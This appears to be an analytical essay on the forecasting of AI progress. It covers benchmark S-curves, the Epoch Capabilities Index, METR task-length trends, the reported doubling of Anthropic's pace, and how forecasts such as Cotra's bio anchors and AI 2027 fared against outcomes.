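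Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency growth matters most for forecasts of whether AI could speed up its own development without more compute or more human researchers. It did so in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. Learning the true rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs combined.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies two kinds of data that would help. One is the training compute of models released since 2024, which developers already know and could publish. Figures for the later stages of training would be especially useful, because too little information is public to estimate any trend for them. The other is efficiency measurements at several scales, which would show how much of the gain depends on compute.

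Outsiders could collect some of the second kind themselves. A run of 10²² FLOP, a thousand times larger than Patel and Han's largest, would take about 9,300 chip-hours on H100s working at 30 percent of peak speed, or roughly $25,000 at the recent rent of $2.74 an hour. A proper experiment would need many such runs, but even a few, using the designs and data of 2019 and 2025, would show whether the gap between old and new methods is wider at 10²² FLOP than at 10¹⁹. If it is, forecasts of efficiency should follow the expected growth in compute. If it is still about 15-fold, a calendar rate near 1.6-fold a year would be easier to defend for pretraining, and the much higher estimates would need another explanation, such as distillation or the later stages of training.

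## Whether benchmark scores and capability indices can be projected

A forecaster who can't estimate precisely how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving can project test results instead. The results are public, and they already reflect the compute, data and methods the developers used. But a percentage score can't exceed 100, and scales without a ceiling are harder to interpret.

### Why a percentage can't grow exponentially

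FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The best model scored 2 percent in late 2024 and 40.7 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. By September 2026 the best score was 94 percent, according to Benjamin Todd's October review of AI forecasts.

The score grew 20-fold in the first year. At that rate it would have passed the maximum of 100 percent in April 2026 and reached about 830 percent by the end of the year. A straight line through the same two scores gives a possible score for September, but only 70 percent.

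The odds of a right answer, meaning the number of problems solved for each one missed, have no ceiling. If the odds grow by a constant factor each year, the score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *t* is the date in years, *t*₀ is the date when the score reaches 50 percent, and *k* is the yearly growth in the logarithm of the odds. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025 the odds rose from 0.02 to 0.69, so *k* was 3.5. Continuing that curve gives 91 percent for September 2026, which is 3 points too low. Fitting a curve to all three scores gives a *k* of 3.8 and a *t*₀ in January 2026. That curve takes 14 months to rise from 10 to 90 percent.

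But the forecast was accurate only because it started from the right score. In December 2024, within weeks of the 2 percent result, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that scored 24 percent. Every forecast below uses only scores that were public by the end of 2025.

| Scores used to draw the curve | Forecast date for 94 percent |
| --- | --- |
| 2% and 24%, taken as a month apart | February 2025 |
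| 2% in late 2024 and 40.7% at the end of 2025 | November 2026 |
| All three | May 2027 |
| 24% in late 2024 and 40.7% at the end of 2025 | January 2030 |
| 2% and 40.7%, with a ceiling of 60% | Never |

The last row allows for problems that no model can solve or that have wrong answers in the answer key. A curve with a 60 percent ceiling passes exactly through both scores and gives 59 percent for September 2026. Early scores are almost no help in estimating the ceiling, because the bottom of an S-curve looks much the same wherever the curve levels off.

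Ho and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Owen that also found performance especially hard to forecast before scores reach the steep part of the curve. They also write that most benchmarks saturate within years, or even months, of their introduction. By the time a forecaster has enough scores to fit a good curve, the benchmark may be only a few months from saturation.

Errors in the questions make the real ceiling uncertain too. Epoch AI has audited FrontierMath and fixed errors in 42 percent of its problems, so the scores from 2024 and 2026 may not come from the same test. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, separate analyses estimate that 5 to 10 percent of the questions are faulty. Such errors matter most when scores are near the maximum. A model that scores 90 percent has solved nine problems for each solvable one it missed if the true maximum is 100 percent, but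 45 if the maximum is 92 percent. Scores can also have a floor, since random guessing gets 25 percent on a test with four options per question.

### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

The AI Digest, a website that follows AI progress, asked people around the end of 2024 to forecast five test scores for the end of 2025. The 421 who answered were mostly early in their careers, and half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. The starting scores in the table include o3's, and the last column divides each forecast error by the gain the median forecaster expected.

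| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Miss as share of expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 44% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 74% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 35% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 4% |

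(On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code a model starts with and 1 is a baseline that human experts set.)

On average, the forecasters missed by about a third of the expected gain. That is a good result for a forecast one year ahead, where the typical error for chip price-performance is about 63 percent of the expected change. But the result covers only five tests in a single year, all measuring skills useful for AI research. The same forecasters did much worse on AI companies' revenue.

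The largest error was on Cybench, at 20 points. Epoch AI suggests two reasons, based on a few dozen written explanations from forecasters. Some forecasters didn't extend the existing trend and said only that the test looked hard. Many also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a model that does well on Cybench might look dangerous and attract scrutiny, but companies published them. A benchmark forecast therefore depends partly on who will run the test and announce the result. The RE-Bench outcome, for instance, comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and two other strong models might have scored higher if someone had tested them.

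Forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, partly because some expected scores to follow an S-curve. They argued that the top score of 72 percent was on the steep part of the curve and that scores would soon reach the practical maximum of around 90 percent. Epoch AI finds it slightly puzzling that this didn't happen. Models have together solved 87 percent of the problems, but no single model scored that high in 2025. The same reasoning would have worked very well for FrontierMath a year later.

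Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted faster gains than those who didn't, but the two groups were about equally accurate. So one year of benchmark scores can't settle whose long-range view is right.

### How the capability index joins the tests together

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the ceiling by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, started with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because there would have been too little overlap to compare them reliably with the others.

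Their program first sets every capability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1. It then predicts each score from the S-curve formula and adjusts all these numbers to minimize the squared differences between the predicted and real scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values. The program doesn't use release dates or training compute, so if capabilities turn out to rise in a straight line over time, that trend wasn't built into the method.

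Suppose an old model gets 50 percent on an easy test. A middle model gets 90 percent on the easy test and 20 percent on a hard one. A new model gets 70 percent on the hard test and never takes the easy one. With both slopes equal to 1, the gaps are:

- middle model above old model: ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2
- hard test above middle model: ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.4
- new model above hard test: ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.8

The new model is therefore 4.4 units above the old one, although they have no test in common. An error in either model's comparison with the middle model would carry over into this estimate. If the middle model had practised on questions like those in the easy test, and would have scored 80 percent without that practice, the actual gap would be 3.6 units.

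The fit determines only the relative positions of capabilities and difficulties. Adding 10 to all of them leaves every predicted score unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. The scale's zero and unit are therefore a matter of convention, and Epoch AI sets them by fixing the capability scores of two models.

A single number also hides specialisation. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability implied, and worse on a test of recognising places from images. More recently, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, but 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. The six-point gap between the two subjects equals about five months of progress at the recent rate, so how far ahead the model is depends a good deal on the subject.

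### From 6 to 14 points a year

Epoch AI fits one line to ten record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It fits another to 13 record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 to June 2026. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. When the first reasoning models came out, their line was already 4.7 points above the other, a one-off jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

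The size and date of the break depend on which models are included in the fit. In an earlier analysis, with data back to December 2021, Epoch AI found that progress sped up from about 8 to about 15 points a year in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model was released. Epoch warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Even GPT-4's score has a 90 percent interval of 121 to 130, which is more than a year of progress at the earlier rate.

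Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran a more careful test, comparing eight curves on four measures of AI capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. The paper fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the next six months, then added one more AI model to the data and repeated the process. This method favors curves that forecast well over those flexible enough to fit past data closely but forecast poorly.

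Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall on three of the four measures (the ECI, METR's task length and an index of mathematics tests). A single straight line did clearly worse. But several curves that keep getting steeper also did well, so the test doesn't show whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up.

The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained them for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect. Epoch AI cautions that the other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Progress on other kinds of work may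 not have sped up as much.

### The index's new method and a new record

In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index. Barry writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values for each quantity and narrows it as scores come in, so it gives a probability distribution for each capability.

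Within days, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) raised a problem with perfect scores. On an S-curve, a model reaches 100 percent only at infinite capability, so the analyst must substitute a slightly lower score. On a test as steep as ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, substituting 99.9 percent instead of 99 percent raises the implied capability by 11 points. Other tests in the index will reduce the effect, but perfect scores will become more common as more tests saturate.

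Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, fitted to data from 1 September, reaches 168 in mid-November, with a 90 percent range of 164 to 174. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is at the top of that range and about five months ahead of the line. In mid-August, the record of 162.5 had been 2 points below the line. Someone checking the forecast would therefore have suspected a slowdown in August and an acceleration in November. Some of the difference may also come from the new method, which was introduced at about the same time.

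### METR's task length and its ceiling

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimates a model's task length from its success rate on a set of mostly software tasks. METR's staff fit an S-curve to the success rate against the logarithm of the time each task takes a skilled person, then find the time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The same curve gives the task length for other success rates. If each doubling of task length halves a model's odds of success, a model that completes 50 percent of 12-hour tasks completes 80 percent of 3-hour tasks, because halving the length twice raises the odds from even to four to one. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls the 80 percent length more useful than the 50 percent length for deciding how much work to hand over without review.

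METR first estimated in March 2025 that task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It noted that progress might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but it based this on only six data points. The figures in Understanding AI clearly show the later acceleration. The doubling times here are calculated from its task lengths and release dates.

| Models | Task length | Months between releases | Doubling time |
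| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 to o1 | 4 to 40 minutes | 21 | 6.3 months |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 40 minutes to 3 hours | 8 | 3.7 months |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 to 12 hours | 6 | 3.0 months |

The best model of February 2025 had a task length of about 50 minutes. Extending the seven-month doubling time from there gives 2.7 hours for February 2026, less than a quarter of the 12 hours that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6. Models had reached 2.7 hours about six months before the forecast date. A four-month doubling time would have given 6.7 hours. The tentative rate based on six recent points was more accurate than the rate based on six years of data, because older data make forecasts worse when a trend has recently changed. Farmer and Lafond found the opposite for technology costs, which were forecast better from longer records.

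Task length has no maximum in principle, but METR can't measure a model's limit without tasks the model fails. A January 2026 update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert.

That is still so few that two tasks can change a model's estimate substantially. Suppose all 31 long tasks were the same length and each doubling of task length halved a model's odds of success. A model that solved 28 of them would have odds of 9.3 to 1, and one that solved 30 would have odds of 30 to 1. The second model's estimated task length would be 3.2 times the first's, a difference of five or six months of progress at recent doubling times. METR could add longer tasks, but someone has to spend days or weeks on each one to find out how long it takes. According to a headline on METR's home page, the abilities most relevant to AI research are "getting harder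 to measure".

### Twice as fast at one company

The newest evidence of acceleration is METR's estimate in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's team of about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying figures.

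| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, plausibly 1.3× to 3× |
| Anthropic's version of the capability index | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| The same index under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4× |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. METR also warns that the benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

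Anthropic withheld some evidence, saying it could help other developers. That evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, which might have narrowed the very wide range of published efficiency rates. METR guesses, based largely on data that outsiders can't check, that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but it calls this guess substantially uncertain.

### Reading it as a real break

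Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes the doubling is real and works out how much help from AI it would require. Growth in training compute hasn't sped up, so better algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. If algorithms normally supply half to two-thirds of progress, they have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate.

Researchers also need compute to run experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find. Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that effective labour increases tenfold, close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report. If compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold a year, the same reasoning gives a factor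 of 12 even before allowing for harder ideas.

The agreement is suggestive, but self-reported speed-ups are weak evidence. The calculation also assumes that doubling the yearly gain in index points means doubling the growth rate of effective compute. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the withheld evidence.

The blogger nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic sped up but doubts that AI assistance was the cause. In a recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 break in the ECI came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's models stayed on their old trend until late 2025, then had a similar twofold break. If AI assistance explains Anthropic's break, it is odd that OpenAI had an equally large one when AI agents were too weak to help much. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a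 year later than OpenAI.

This objection is strong because it explains both breaks with one cause, and because the industry as a whole has not doubled its pace twice. METR saw internal evidence about the cause that nostalgebraist did not see, and it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. The two accounts differ mostly about why the faster pace has lasted.

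Others suspect a jump rather than a faster trend. Mowshowitz writes that anyone looking only at public models could see a single step at Claude Mythos, Anthropic's larger model of April 2026, with progress at the old rate before and after it. By Anthropic's own figures, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, from the same month, was only 1 point above. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out the single step. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. That would still be a large acceleration, but a forecaster who treated the jump as part of the slope would overestimate later progress.

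### Reading it as an artefact of the scale

The index could also speed up even if underlying progress did not. The S-curve formula determines the spacing of the points, so going from 150 to 160 may not be as big an improvement as going from 120 to 130. A different scale could keep every model in the same order but straighten the 2024 bend. Ho and colleagues think the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have yet done well on them. That could inflate the scores of the first models to succeed.

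METR's measure is in hours rather than the ECI's arbitrary units, and its growth also sped up. But the two measures are not independent. In Ho and colleagues' data, the capability score accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of task length, and both measures favour work that a computer can mark.

Comparing dates instead of points avoids the problem, because stretching the scale doesn't change when each model reached a given score. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's first small reasoning model, o1-mini, scored 136.6 in September 2024. No model without reasoning matched it until GPT-4.5, five and a half months later. So the jump in 2024 was real, at least on these tests. This method can't confirm the steeper slope that followed, because only reasoning models have reached the higher scores.

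It can be used on Anthropic's acceleration, though.

| Score | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 147 | o3, April 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 5.5 months |
| 150 | GPT-5, August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 3.6 months |
| 155 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 1.8 months |

Anthropic's score rose from 147 to 155 in 129 days, while OpenAI had taken 239 days to make the same gain. In June 2026, Anthropic achieved the highest score yet with Claude Fable 5. Each score is uncertain by a point or two, and following a leader is usually easier than leading. Still, Anthropic's faster progress relative to OpenAI can't be an artefact of the scale, although the scale could account for part of the 1.4-fold acceleration across all developers.

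### How much data would settle it

The record-setting reasoning models scatter around Epoch AI's line by about 1.16 points, and about 7.5 of them have come out each year. If a new trend has the same scatter, the standard error of its slope is roughly

*s* × √12 / (√*r* × *T*^1.5)

where *s* is the scatter, *r* is the number of models a year and *T* is the number of years of data. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a change at the usual 5 percent significance level, the change has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The first two rows below use this formula, and the last uses the equivalent one for a curve. One company might produce about four such models a year.

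| Change in the rate of progress | Whole frontier | One company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 to 28 points a year | 5 months | 7 months |
| 14 to 20 points a year | 9 months | 12 months |
| Starts at 14 and rises by another 7 every year | 22 months | 25 months |

These are minimum times, because the calculation treats the old rate as known and the scale as fixed. The shortest times are also based on three or four models. Even so, the year of data since October 2025 should be enough to detect a doubling at Anthropic, but not to determine whether the pace is still rising, which matters more for a long forecast.

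The cause of the change in speed should take longer to identify than the change itself. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's rate should level off. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the rate should keep rising, and other companies with equally good models should speed up too. Scores would be much the same under both explanations for the first year after the break, so public data may not show which is right until late 2027.

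Epoch AI's September line would reach about 184 by the end of 2027. Starting from Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174, growth of 14 points a year gives 190, and growth of 28 points a year gives 206. The lowest and highest of these forecasts differ by 22 points, or about a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year, even though they extend only 13 months ahead.

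## What happened when the trends were combined into one forecast

A forecast of when AGI will arrive has to combine several of these trends, and an error in any one of them carries through to the date. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report is the best test of such a forecast so far, because she set out each part separately and six years have passed.

### Cotra's forecast, part by part

Cotra calculated the growth rate of effective compute by multiplying growth in training compute (spending times hardware price-performance) by growth in algorithmic efficiency. In 2023 Tom Davidson added AI's expected contribution to AI research, which moved the median date for AGI from the early 2050s to the early 2040s. In 2025 John Crox checked both models against Epoch AI's newer data, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* relies on his figures.

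| Growth per year | Forecast | Later estimate | Estimate ÷ forecast | Share of the error (logarithmic) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | 2.8× | 3.6× | 1.3 | 23% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× | 2.3 | 77% |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× | 3.0 | 100% |

(The compute forecast of 2.8 is the total of 3.6 divided by 1.3.)

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and hardware, and so more or less predicted the boom in data centres. Neither allowed for longer training runs, and the 1.4-fold yearly growth in training time is enough to explain all of the remaining error in compute.

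About three quarters of the total error came from algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra assumed would grow by 30 percent a year. The later estimate is 200 percent. At her rate, the compute needed for a task halves every 32 months. She started from a study of image classifiers, where the halving time was 16 months, but expected slower progress towards AGI. She reasoned that researchers could tune their methods directly to a narrow test, but couldn't yet measure progress on a model that didn't exist. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

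That judgement contributed less to the error than the study itself did. With a 16-month halving time, she would have forecast that effective compute would grow 4.7-fold a year, still less than half the later estimate. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task, and that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the gains.

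At the forecast rate of 3.6-fold a year, effective compute would grow about 2,200-fold in six years. At the later rate of 10.7-fold a year, it would grow about 1.5 million-fold, so the forecast was 690 times too low. Effective compute reached the six-year forecast 2.8 years early. If AGI needs twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than developers had in 2020, reaching that level would take 22 years at the forecast rate and 12 years at the later rate.

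Cotra's range was also too narrow. She gave AGI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving by the date that was the median forecast when Alexander wrote. Her strange-looking guesses about how much compute AGI needs added little error by comparison, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible guess would hardly have changed her result.

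### The score is an estimate too

Another account of the same comparison gives 2.5-fold growth as the forecast and 12-fold as the outcome. Its outcome differs because it assumes that training compute grew about fourfold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Both accounts assume that efficiency tripled.

The forecast of 2.5 comes from the original settings of the interactive version of Davidson's model. Under these settings, world output grows 3 percent a year, the share of output spent on chips grows 19 percent a year, and the share of chips used for training grows 55 percent a year. Together these make training compute grow 1.9-fold a year. Efficiency grows about 1.25-fold a year, and slightly better chips account for the rest of the 2.5. With these figures, efficiency accounts for 56 percent of the error instead of 77 percent.

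Demographers can check a projection against a census, but there is no comparable count of effective compute. The table therefore compares Cotra's forecast with several possible outcomes within the range of published estimates.

| Actual growth in training compute | Actual growth in efficiency | Actual growth in effective compute | Efficiency's share of the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6× | 2× | 7.2× | 62% |
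| 3.6× | 3× | 10.7× | 77% |
| 3.6× | 6× | 22× | 85% |
| 5× | 2× | 10× | 42% |
| 5× | 3× | 15× | 59% |

Effective compute grew at least twice as fast as forecast in every row, so it is fairly certain that the forecast was too low, though less certain that algorithmic efficiency was the main reason.

Alexander adds that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, which matches what many forecasters now expect. This match is only limited support for the method, because the new growth rates alone moved the date only to late 2034. Crox also guessed that the AI of late 2024 could already do about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, which cut the compute needed for AGI by nearly four orders of magnitude.

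### Adding errors and multiplying them

Demographers start with the existing population, add births and migrants, and subtract deaths. If they expect 16 births, 8 deaths and 2 net arrivals a year for every thousand people, they project annual growth of 1 percent. If births and net arrivals are then 30 percent lower than expected and deaths are 30 percent higher, all three errors make the projection too high, and after six years it is 4.8 percent too high.

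Over six years, the error in efficiency made Cotra's forecast about 150 times too low, and the error in training compute made it 4.6 times too low. The errors multiplied, so the combined forecast was about 690 times too low. It had no large stock carried over from 2020 to dampen either error.

Errors in world population projections also partly cancel across a couple of hundred countries. A forecast of frontier AI has only a few factors, and the errors in them probably tend to be in the same direction. When AI looks promising, companies spend more on chips, train for longer and hire more researchers, so a forecaster who underestimates the boom will underestimate several growth rates at once.

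A reader commenting on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, suggested another reason errors might be correlated. Forecasters may adjust their assumptions until the answer sounds reasonable to the people around them. If Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have lowered something else. The reader noted that when she later shortened her forecast, she attributed the change largely to "thinking about things more and talking about them with people", not to events. Alexander replied that she had little choice about the rate of algorithmic progress because only one suitable study existed. He is probably right about that parameter, but the reader's suspicion is hard to test for the forecast as a whole.

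### How the AI 2027 forecasters changed their dates

The AI 2027 scenario combined trends in compute, algorithms and task length with a model of AI speeding up research. Its two best-known forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, have since published regular revisions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says newspapers exaggerated the first revision. The scenario showed the year the forecasters thought most likely, which was earlier than their median, the date by which they gave even odds. Several newspapers compared that year with a new median, which made the revision look larger than it was.

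The table gives medians except in the last row. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI that, working alone, would be more useful to a company than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
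| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The forecast dates moved later in 2025, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes this mostly to the forecasters rebuilding their model rather than to new evidence. With Lifland's settings, the new model put full automation of coding about five years later than the old one. About two of those years came from expecting less help from AI before full automation. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to research and contained a bug. Slower growth in compute and staff, the compute needed for experiments, and revised parameters each added about one more year.

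Kokotajlo also changed his forecast in response to evidence, moving his median to the end of 2029 after a conversation in August 2025 with the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach a task length of 8 hours by then, but they hadn't. Task length was doubling every 135 days that year, compared with about 185 days in 2024. The dates moved later even though the measured trend was speeding up, because the forecasters had allowed for an even bigger jump.

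The AI Futures Project reversed direction in April 2026. New models had kept to the faster trend, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for task length from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle from three years to one. He based this second change on how much Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him rather than on a measurement of the threshold. At a steady four-month doubling time, it alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months, from the forecast.

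Other forecasters with much the same information changed their forecasts less. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the original AI 2027 forecast, had predicted superhuman coders in 2032. In its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), written in April, the company's forecaster moved the date one year earlier, to 2031.

By August the forecasters had their new method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Lifland and colleagues give Kokotajlo's central guesses as a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and gives a date of May 2028. But estimates of present uplift varied widely. A METR study had found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4. Starting from 1.2 moves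 the date to May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027.

Kokotajlo's full forecast in August had an 80 percent range from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts again in November because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. They took this to imply that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance of AGI before 2028.

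Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The February date comes from keeping only the runs of their existing model that match METR's figure. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4 percent of runs had such a large speed-up. Several of the other methods use Anthropic's reports about its own staff and models, so the agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent.

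The scenario has been more accurate than these swings suggest. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measured quantities were moving at about 65 percent of the pace in AI 2027. A later note raised this to 75 percent, and the August update put it at 70 to 90 percent. At that pace, the world would have fallen two to five months behind the scenario in its first sixteen months. These percentages depend on how the predictions are weighted. In February, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75 percent, because nearly half the predictions were about compute.

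### Missed revenue forecasts

Revenue forecasts are easier to check than forecasts of effective compute because companies have to count their revenue. The 421 people in the AI Digest survey also forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and Epoch AI puts the actual figure at $30.4 billion.

Part of this was base error, meaning an error in the starting figure. The survey gave starting revenue of $4.7 billion, but its number for OpenAI was several months old, and total revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated baseline accounts for 48 percent of the error and faster growth for the other 52 percent. Revenue reached the forecast level about five months early.

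Cotra entered the same survey and came third. She reports in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she forecast about $17 billion. She overestimated progress on almost every benchmark. Her errors were the opposite of those people are usually thought to make, which are expecting too little progress on tests and too much practical usefulness.

She forecast $110 billion for December 2026, with a 60 percent range of $60 billion to $300 billion. If the three companies' combined revenue had kept growing at the previous year's rate of 4.8-fold a year, it would have reached about $75 billion by the end of July. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by then, so even extending that rate would have produced too low a forecast.

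Some revenue forecasts have been too high. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an October TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. Anthropic was growing very fast at the time, so a forecast for the whole industry could be accurate even if the forecasts for its two largest companies were wrong.

Revenue growth gives implausible results when extrapolated for more than a few years. In late 2025 the AI Futures Project calculated that revenue of $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Its forecasters called the extrapolation somewhat silly because every earlier fast-growing technology industry had levelled off, but they gave it some weight because AI could in principle do any kind of work.

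### Who expected too little

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed eighteen months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that events they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

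The misses were largest in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. In August 2025 he forecast that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, and they passed that score a year early.

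Forecasts of everyday use were more accurate. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7 percent. Todd and most others also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated equal percentage-point gains as equally hard when benchmark scores were low. On a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as going from 10 to 20 percent, because both double the score.

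Cotra made a similar mistake in 2026. In January she forecast that the ECI would reach 169 by the end of the year, almost exactly the record at the time plus a year of growth at the recent rate. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, though Epoch AI had changed its method by then. She had also forecast a task length of 24 hours. Less than two months later, in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she called her software forecasts much too conservative.

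### Whether extrapolators beat sceptics

The AI Futures Project writes that forecasts made by extending measured trends probably have a better record than intuition alone. Todd's review supports this, but it covers a single period in which progress sped up. Anyone who expected the faster trend to last would have done well on most of his questions, so the many misses he lists come partly from the same mistake of expecting a return to the old trend.

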